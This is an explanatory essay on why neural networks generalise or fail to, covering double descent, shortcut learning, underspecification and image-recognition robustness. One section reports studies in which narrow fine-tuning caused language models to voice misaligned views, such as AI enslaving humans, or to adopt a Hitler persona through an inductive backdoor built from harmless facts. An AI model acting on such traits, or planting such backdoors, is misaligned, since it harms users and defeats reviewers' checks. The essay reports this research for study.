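Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose instead that the earlier training builds useful mechanisms, such as counters. In their experiments, training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. A counter that works only up to some length would fit the results for AⁿBⁿ. The earlier training clearly gave the network a useful bias, but probably not the preference for short definitions that McCoy and Griffiths wanted to transfer.

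### Why adding parameters can lower the error

Statisticians long expected test error to fall as a model gains parameters, then rise as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) shows that the error can fall again if the model keeps growing past the point where it fits the training data exactly. Wilson traces this pattern, called double descent, back to at least 1989.

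Suppose a learner estimates the temperature as a weighted sum of readings from cheap thermometers, each typically off by one degree. On the two training days, the true temperatures were 10 and 20 degrees. Thermometer A read 11 and 19, thermometer B read 12 and 19, and thermometer C read 9 and 21. Each thermometer adds one parameter, its weight. If many sets of weights fit both days exactly, the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent reaches the same set if all the weights start at zero.

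| Thermometers used | Fitted weights | Typical error on a new day of 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15 |
| A | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 2.63 and −1.58 | 3.2 |
| A, B and C | 0.26, 0.18 and 0.56 | 0.6 |

With two weights and two days, only one set of weights fits exactly. That set needs a large positive weight and a large negative one to cancel the errors in the training readings, and on a new day these weights magnify each thermometer's error. With three weights, infinitely many sets fit, and the one with the smallest weights is not far from a plain average. The third thermometer also adds information, but that explains little of the improvement, because a plain average would be off by 0.7 degrees with two thermometers and 0.6 with three.

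Wilson argues that double descent and the random-label results have the same explanation, and that neither is special to neural networks. He recommends a very large hypothesis space with a soft preference for its simpler members, whereas designers used to avoid overfitting by restricting the space. His example is a polynomial trained to minimise the misfit plus a penalty, Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. Such a polynomial fits a straight line to data that lie on one, but its high powers still let it fit pure noise. In Wilson's tests on three target functions, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both a polynomial of order 2 and an unpenalised one of order 15, whatever the amount of data.

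The bound with P(h) from the previous section makes this argument precise, because its margin shrinks as the trained network becomes more compressible. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes will almost never compress below 166,000 bits, and at that size the bound's margin exceeds 100 percentage points. For a network with millions of parameters that learned the true CIFAR-10 labels, Wilson cites a guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error is at most 16.6 per cent. Compressibility therefore distinguishes the network that learned true labels from the one that fitted random labels, which parameter count could not do, but it does not explain why training leads to a compressible network.

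### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A preference for simple rules would do harm if it kept a network from learning exceptions. Most English verbs add "-ed" in the past tense, but a speaker also has to memorise "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this problem with a mathematical model in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of d random numbers. The rule labels most training inputs by the sign of a fixed weighted sum of these numbers. The remaining fraction ε are "facts", which are labelled by coin toss. The learner isn't told which inputs are facts. To succeed, it must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the labels of the facts.

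A learner that can only compute a weighted sum cannot both learn the rule and store the facts. Even with exactly the right weights for the rule, it would get half the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues compare it with extremely wide networks in which the first layer keeps its random parameters and only the last layer learns. These networks compare a new input with every training input, and for the purposes of the model their measure of similarity is μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ². Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs, which is about 1 if they are identical and about 1/√d in size if they are unrelated. At d = 10,000, unrelated inputs have a ρ of about 0.01 and a ρ² of about 0.0001. The linear term represents the rule, and the squared term can store the facts with little effect on other answers because it is close to zero unless the new input repeats a training input.

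How well this works depends on the balance between the two terms. For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ at which a network recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any network of this type can. The ratio is about 1.03 if a tenth of the labels are facts and 0.44 if half are. When the linear term is too strong, the network needs regularisation to learn the rule as well as possible, and regularisation makes it forget facts. When the linear term is too weak, the network remembers the facts but applies the rule less accurately.

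Even with the best balance between learning the rule and memorising the facts, a hundred times as much data cuts the network's error on the rule by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred for an ideal learner that did not have to memorise the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn all their layers. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photographs of cars, which made up a fifth of the training set. They then froze all but the last layer of each trained network and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. A network with random features forgot a substantial share of the car labels when regularisation was set to the best amount for classifying new cats and dogs. A trained four-layer network forgot none at its best amount. This test is easier than the mathematical model, because the rule visibly does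 not apply to a picture of a car, whereas the form of "go" gives no sign that its past tense is irregular.

### Straight lines outside the data

Far from the training data, the type of neuron largely determines what a network predicts. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of ReLUs can only build functions from linear pieces that meet at kinks. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that when an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network is trained by gradient descent with squared error, its predictions approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines matched the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match.

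Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. In an idealised version, it joins points on the curve, spaced h apart in x, with straight pieces and extends the last piece beyond 1. The last piece has slope 2 − h, so at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, the network predicts 1 + 2(2 − h), or 5 − 2h. It predicts 4 with 4 pieces, 4.8 with 20 and 4.98 with 200. A larger network can use more pieces and follow the curve more closely between −1 and 1, but its prediction at 3 only gets closer to 5. More examples from the same range have the same effect.

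A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear rule correctly if its training data extend in all directions from the origin. Xu and colleagues note that this condition fails when some combinations of features are missing, for example if camels appear only in deserts in the training data. For other rules, the designer has to supply a suitable nonlinear operation. A two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network of the same neurons extrapolated them less well, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

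### What a larger network changes

Larger networks often have a stronger preference for simple functions. Wilson cites evidence that trained larger networks can be compressed into less memory than smaller ones, and that larger language models generate simpler sequences. He calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that adding parameters increases the number of parameter settings that give simple functions faster than the number that give complex ones. Larger networks can also store more exceptions. In the rules-and-facts model, wider networks were better at learning the rule while memorising the facts, and only sufficiently wide ones could recall every fact. Scaling laws describe empirically how quickly error falls with size.

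Making a network larger does not add an assumption that is missing from both its design and its data. However wide a perceptron is, its architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the perceptron with three hidden layers has 43 per cent more parameters than the one with a single hidden layer but scored only two percentage points higher, while the convolutional networks scored at least 23 points higher than either. This difference in size is too small to show what a far larger perceptron could learn from far more images, but it would have to learn from those images what convolution builds in.

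A stronger preference for simplicity can even make generalisation worse when the simplest rule that fits is a shortcut that works only in training, like the nurses' red wristband. According to *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, when a hard problem seems to have an easy solution, that solution is likely to be a shortcut.

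## Why do networks learn the wrong feature?

The example of the nurses' red wristbands is invented, but networks have made the same kind of mistake with real patients. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on how common the disease was there. The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the situations that matter.

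Machine learning also has a legend about a tank detector that learned the wrong feature, and animals can learn the wrong feature too. Geirhos and colleagues mention rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colours they can barely distinguish, until experimenters found that they were smelling the paint.

### Birds and their backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of images called Waterbirds to study shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In training, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. In the test images, half of each kind are on water and half are on land.

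A rule that classifies birds only by background is right for 95 per cent of the training birds, and of new birds with the same mix of backgrounds. On the balanced test it scores 50 per cent, no better than chance, because only half the birds are on the matching background, and it misclassifies every waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on these images. The table compares its accuracy with that of the background rule. The averages weight each group of birds by its share of the training images, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy on any group.

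| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads only the background | 95% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 after one pass through the training images | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50 after it fits every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% |

After one pass through the training data, the network scored almost the same as the background rule. Further training helped, but the fully trained network still misclassified 40 per cent of the worst group. Average accuracy barely reflects these errors because the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Misclassifying 40 per cent of such birds would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

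Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be correct. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the collection labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

The network learns the background first, even though a perfect bird recogniser would be five percentage points more accurate in training. The loss partly explains why. A classifier that assigns 95 per cent probability to the kind of bird that matches the background has an average cross-entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for one that gives both answers even odds. Once the average reaches 0.20, 19 birds in 20 have a loss of only 0.05, so their gradients are small and change the network little. The network can then memorise the remaining 240 or so birds one by one.

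Penalising large parameters made this worse. With a strong penalty, a network trained in the ordinary way scored only 21.3 per cent on the worst group, probably because it could no longer memorise the exceptions and still relied on the background.

### When training cannot choose between rules

In some datasets, the shortcut contains information that the intended feature lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have marked a lesion because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate classifier for the training distribution has to use the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious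 feature can lower the error on familiar data.

D'Amour and colleagues focus mainly on underspecification, in which many trained networks score equally on familiar tests yet behave differently elsewhere. The intended rule may then fit the training distribution as well as any other, but nothing in training favours it.

They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic, in which infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D while nearly everyone is still susceptible, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early growth of 0.2 per day would fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the first case, each patient initially infects three others, and the epidemic peaks with 30 per cent of the population infected at once. In the second, each patient initially infects 1.4 others, and the peak is about 4.5 per cent. Even accurate early case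 counts can't distinguish these forecasts on their own.

The same problem appears when researchers retrain a network with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. All runs began with the same pretrained parameters and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small final classifier.

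On sentence pairs like those in their training data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy averaged 19 per cent and ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most runs had learned something close to a rule that one sentence implies another if they share the same words.

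Whatever the seed, no run got more than 4 per cent right on passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "The student stopped the doctor". The training examples and the pretrained model evidently favoured the shared-words rule, and chance determined how far each run departed from it on other sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that handled word order better and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss, which suggests that the two groups learned distinct solutions.

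D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences between image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

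They repeated the test with a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. Its average accuracy was much higher, at 86.2 per cent on ordinary images and 55.5 per cent on pixelated ones. The standard deviation between runs fell to 0.8 points for pixelated images but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points for images with reduced contrast. All runs of this network shared the same pretrained parameters, so the standard deviations don't include any variation from pretraining.

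A larger network can even vary more between training runs when tested on familiar data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. This shows that adding parameters doesn't reliably remove underspecification, though two sizes on one small dataset don't establish a trend.

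### When a larger network relies more on the shortcut

The clearest evidence that making a network larger can worsen its reliance on shortcuts comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They reweighted the training examples, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all groups counted equally. On Waterbirds, reweighting gives the 56 waterbirds on land as much total weight as the thousands of landbirds on land.

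Their other dataset was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network has to decide whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so gender is a shortcut. They made a small ResNet up to 96 times as wide. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6 per cent on its worst group, but networks wide enough to fit all the training images had worst-group errors above 60 per cent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for the best model that fitted every training image. Average error fell as the models grew, as double descent would predict.

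Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that networks tend to memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the best rule based on the bird itself gets 400 of the 4,795 training images wrong, because some birds are small or half hidden, while the background rule gets only about 240 wrong. A small network cannot memorise hundreds of exceptions, so reweighting the four groups equally pushes it towards the bird rule. The background rule fails on two of the groups, giving it a weighted error of 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the bird rule if its mistakes are spread evenly. A large network can memorise the exceptions to either rule and reach zero training error. Reweighting then makes no difference, because the errors it multiplies are already zero, and the network learns the background rule because that leaves about 160 fewer images to memorise.

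Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this explanation. They created 3,000 examples in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time and was much less noisy than the feature that determined the label. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55 per cent. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time, or when the experimenters replaced it with noise.

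The harm appeared when the exceptions were rare, the shortcut was easier to read than the intended feature, and training used reweighting. Without reweighting, accuracy on the worst group was poor at every network size. These results therefore don't show that every large network relies more on shortcuts.

### Classifiers that model the whole image

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, and it can stop improving once any feature predicts the label well. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead trained networks to estimate how probable the image is given each label, then used Bayes' rule to choose a label from these estimates. In a photo of a bird, such a network must model the bird as well as the background, because both are part of the image.

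A waterbird on land shows how this can help. Land is the background for 95 per cent of landbirds and 5 per cent of waterbirds, so it is 19 times as common for landbirds. Suppose the shape of the bird's bill is 100 times as common among waterbirds, and that bill and background are independent for each kind of bird. If both kinds are equally common, the odds are 100 to 19 in favour of "waterbird", a probability of 84 per cent. If the bill were blurred and what could be seen of it were only 10 times as common among waterbirds, the odds would be 19 to 10 in favour of "landbird", the wrong answer.

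Li and colleagues compared the two methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other datasets: Camelyon17 (tissue slides, tested on a new hospital), FMoW (satellite images, tested on later years and the worst region) and CivilComments (toxic comments, tested on the worst group).

| Dataset | Familiar test: ordinary | Familiar test: generative | Shifted test or worst group: ordinary | Shifted test or worst group: generative |
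|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The ordinary classifiers started from random parameters, which may be why they scored lower on Waterbirds than the 60 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues got from a pretrained network. The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests, but the one for CivilComments scored almost 11 points lower on familiar data.

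The generative image classifier's advantage on Waterbirds comes partly from its encoder, which had already been trained on other pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple compression fitted to Waterbirds alone, accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4 to 61.7 per cent. That is still almost twice the ordinary classifier's score, and on Camelyon17 the simple compression did better than the encoder.

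Larger generative classifiers did better on both familiar and shifted tests for FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, however, a smaller model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on limited data. Making the ordinary classifiers larger mostly didn't help. On CivilComments, the generative classifier scored 61.4 per cent on the worst group, while an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters scored 35.7 per cent, so the training objective mattered more than size there. The image comparison is less conclusive because the generative network, with 395 million parameters, was far larger than any of the ordinary ones.

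### Goals and character traits

A network that relies on a shortcut may still generalise widely. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that label abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although people see no guitar in many of them. These networks apply a rule far beyond their training images, but the rule depends on a feature nobody intended. A network that had failed to generalise at all would give useless answers on unfamiliar inputs. The difference matters most for systems that act, because an agent that keeps its skill can competently do the wrong thing, whereas one that has lost it usually just stops working.

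Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so going to the right end earned the same reward as getting the coin, just as fever and cough gave the same diagnoses at the first clinic. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in only a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

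The same ambiguity can affect how a language model behaves towards people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost no such answers. They had selected these eight questions, and the rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set that they fixed in advance.

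Two control experiments help to explain the result. Fine-tuning did not have this effect when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for the same insecure code for a computer-security class. The original insecure-code dataset fits both "write flawed code" and "harm the user", and the stated classroom purpose removes the second interpretation. The model seems to have learned some of the broader trait, though the controls do not show how its parameters represent it.

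The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), reports a rate of about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o. In the original experiments, the smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect unless it had to answer in the format of code. This suggests that the effect grows with capability, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and they also differ in their training. The effect doesn't require a large model, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in a model of only half a billion parameters by training it on harmful advice.

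The trait does not have to be malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the nineteenth century". In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and the model took on his persona. Each fact was harmless on its own, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

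### What each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to vary the shortcut while keeping the right answer the same, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. This works only if someone knows what to vary, or if the data happen to vary it. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts because of natural regularities such as cows standing on grass.

Reweighting and a related method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), require even more specific knowledge. Group DRO trains the network to reduce the loss on the group where it is currently highest, so somebody must first define the groups and assign every training image to one. With these labels and a strong penalty on large parameters, Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 84.6 per cent. Without the stronger penalty, group DRO reached 76.9 per cent on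 that group and did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, because the network had already memorised the training images in every group.

Group DRO can help even when the groups are not exactly right. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced "male" in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 with the correct attribute and 37.8 for ordinary training with the same penalty. Missing labels can reduce accuracy more. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that group DRO reached 83 per cent on the smaller Waterbirds groups with all group labels available, but about 44 per cent with only some of them, below the 60 per cent for ordinary training.

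Even complete labels cover only the differences that somebody thought to record. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* found that most methods lost accuracy on the worst group when the mix of species within the smaller Waterbirds groups changed between training and testing.

Some methods try to find the exceptions without labels. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network, assumes that the shortcut fails on the examples this network gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training a second. When Li and colleagues compared methods without using knowledge of the shortcut to choose the settings, Just Train Twice scored 32.9 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group, almost the same as ordinary training. The method can't find the exceptions if the first network has already memorised them, because that network then gets them right.

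Generative classifiers need no group labels, but they do better than ordinary classifiers only if the intended feature is the more consistent one. When Li and colleagues made the intended feature four times as noisy in artificial data, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted cases. This resembles the example of the blurred bill, where the background outweighed the evidence from the bird.

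D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that a system needs, because tests on familiar data cannot verify that the system has it. Explicit tests can help developers choose between networks that otherwise look equal, but only for the behaviours they cover. Of the 100 BERT runs, the best on swapped subjects and objects gets 66 per cent of those pairs right but no more than 4 per cent of the passives.

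## Does robust image recognition come from larger models or from broader data?

For image recognition, researchers have built many of the explicit tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommend, using new photographs, sketches and silhouettes. The best networks now do far better on most of these tests than the best networks did in 2019. But both the networks and their training sets grew during those years, so the overall record isn't enough to tell which caused the improvement.

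### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the originals. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

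Models ranked in almost the same order on the new photographs as on the old ImageNet test set, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This suggests that years of reusing the old test set did not cause the drop in accuracy. If luck on the old set explained the drop, the newest models should have gained little on the new photographs.

A flaw in how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test explains much of the drop in accuracy. They tried to match the old test's difficulty by using the share of paid workers who agreed that a photograph showed its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that an unclear photograph sometimes gets a high share by luck when only a few workers see it. The new pool held more unclear photographs, so more of them ended up in the new test. When Engstrom and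 Ilyas's team corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Harder photographs do not fully explain the networks' lower accuracy, though. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people label both sets, and counted any correct label when a photograph showed several objects. The people were equally accurate on both sets, while every network was less accurate on the new one.

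### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for many other shifts. They plotted each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. The points usually lay close to a straight line. Networks with different architectures fell on the same line, as did networks trained for longer or on more examples from the same distribution.

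The line is straight only after each accuracy is converted to a number z, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If z is always 0.35 lower on shifted data than on familiar data, a network with 76.2 per cent accuracy on familiar data gets about 64 per cent on shifted data, one with 85 per cent gets about 75, and one with 99 per cent gets about 98. The gap in accuracy narrows as familiar accuracy rises, even though no network is especially resistant to the shift.

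Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on familiar data predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) define it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* as

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(familiar accuracy of f),

where β is the fitted line. Suppose one network scores 76.2 per cent on the old ImageNet test and 70.1 per cent on the rebuilt one. If the line predicts 64.3 per cent, its effective robustness is 5.8 points. A larger network that scores 85 and 75 per cent, exactly on the line, has an effective robustness of zero. Someone who needs to classify the new photographs should still choose the larger network. The measure is useful for a different purpose, which is to find out whether a training method reduces the damage from a shift or merely improves recognition in general.

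Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks and found that most techniques meant to increase robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. Resistance to artificial damage, such as added noise, often did not carry over to new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but still left a large gap between accuracy on the original test images and accuracy on the shifted ones.

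Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the line, with much weaker correlations for the Camelyon17 tissue slides and for some kinds of artificially damaged images. The 50 ResNet-50 runs described earlier fit this pattern, since their ordinary scores poorly predicted their scores on pixelated images.

### CLIP leaves the line

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a network whose accuracy on several shifted tests was far above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and the caption belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest, so it needs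 no labelled ImageNet examples.

The largest CLIP network and ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, are equally accurate on the ordinary ImageNet test. The difference between their scores on a shifted test is therefore a rough estimate of CLIP's effective robustness.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
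| ObjectNet: household objects in odd places and from odd angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch: drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A: photographs selected because a ResNet got them wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the advantage, because the way its photographs were chosen puts networks like ResNet-101 at a disadvantage, but the other rows still show a large difference. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labels, CLIP's accuracy on the ordinary test rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly.

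CLIP differed from earlier networks in many ways that could have explained its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs, which let them use CLIP's training method on ImageNet images. The resulting networks were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. In their experiments, the diversity of the training images was the main cause of robustness, while the number of images, the captions and the loss function contributed little or nothing.

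Diversity depends on more than the number of sources. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP networks on six public collections of captioned images and found that no collection was best for every shift. Networks trained on a mix of collections were often less robust than a network trained on the best single collection.

The line for ImageNet networks may also be the wrong standard for CLIP, because ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet and CLIP was not. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy on shifted images from tests that cover both ImageNet and the web images, and CLIP's apparent advantage shrank. CLIP still recognises far more drawings than ResNet-101, but this may be because drawings differ less from CLIP's training data.

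### Were the tests still unfamiliar?

Captioned images from the web include many sketches, cartoons and toys, so CLIP's training data may contain near-copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether such near-copies explain CLIP's success. They removed images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. A CLIP network trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but kept most of its accuracy overall.

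This removed the sketches closest to the test sketches but left others in the training set, so a network could still learn how drawings in general differ from photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole visual domains. They built one training set of natural photographs and another of renditions such as paintings and drawings. Networks trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions than networks whose training included some. Much of CLIP's robustness to changes of style therefore comes from having seen those styles in training.

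Broad data can thus help in two ways. A model can learn features from it that work on new cases, which explains why CLIP did well without near-copies of the test images in its training data. Broad data also leaves fewer cases unfamiliar to the model, which is useful in practice but doesn't help with a style or object missing from the training set.

Even familiar concepts may need a great deal of data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often about 4,000 concepts appear in five pretraining collections, then tested 34 models on them. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a model recognised a kind of beetle 40 per cent of the time after 1,000 training images and 50 per cent after 10,000, the trend would predict 60 per cent after 100,000 and 70 per cent after a million.

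The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for the similarity between training and test images. It is still mainly a correlation, and some common concepts may be easier to recognise for other reasons. But if it holds, collecting more web images at random is a poor way to teach a model rare concepts, because most of the new images will show common ones.

### People and networks

Accuracy on photographs can hide differences in how people and networks recognise objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed people and networks pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The same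 architecture reached 81 per cent after they trained it on images whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings.

This result counts against the claim in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data will not fix it. Kayyam works for BrainChip, which sells AI hardware. A weaker version of the claim could still be right, because a network can match an outline by its local edges without combining them into a whole.

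Kato, He and colleagues (2026) tested recognition of whole shapes in a study published in *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks, according to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some repeated a small object across the whole image, which kept its details but destroyed the overall outline.

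None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures. People did better whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. In a further experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the figures easily, but most networks failed and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Networks trained on images and text were more human-like in general, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

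The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that AI systems correctly identified the silhouette of a bear and the outline of a banana. Networks can recognise these images and still score lower on average across 48 categories. A plain silhouette also has no crosses to mislead the network.

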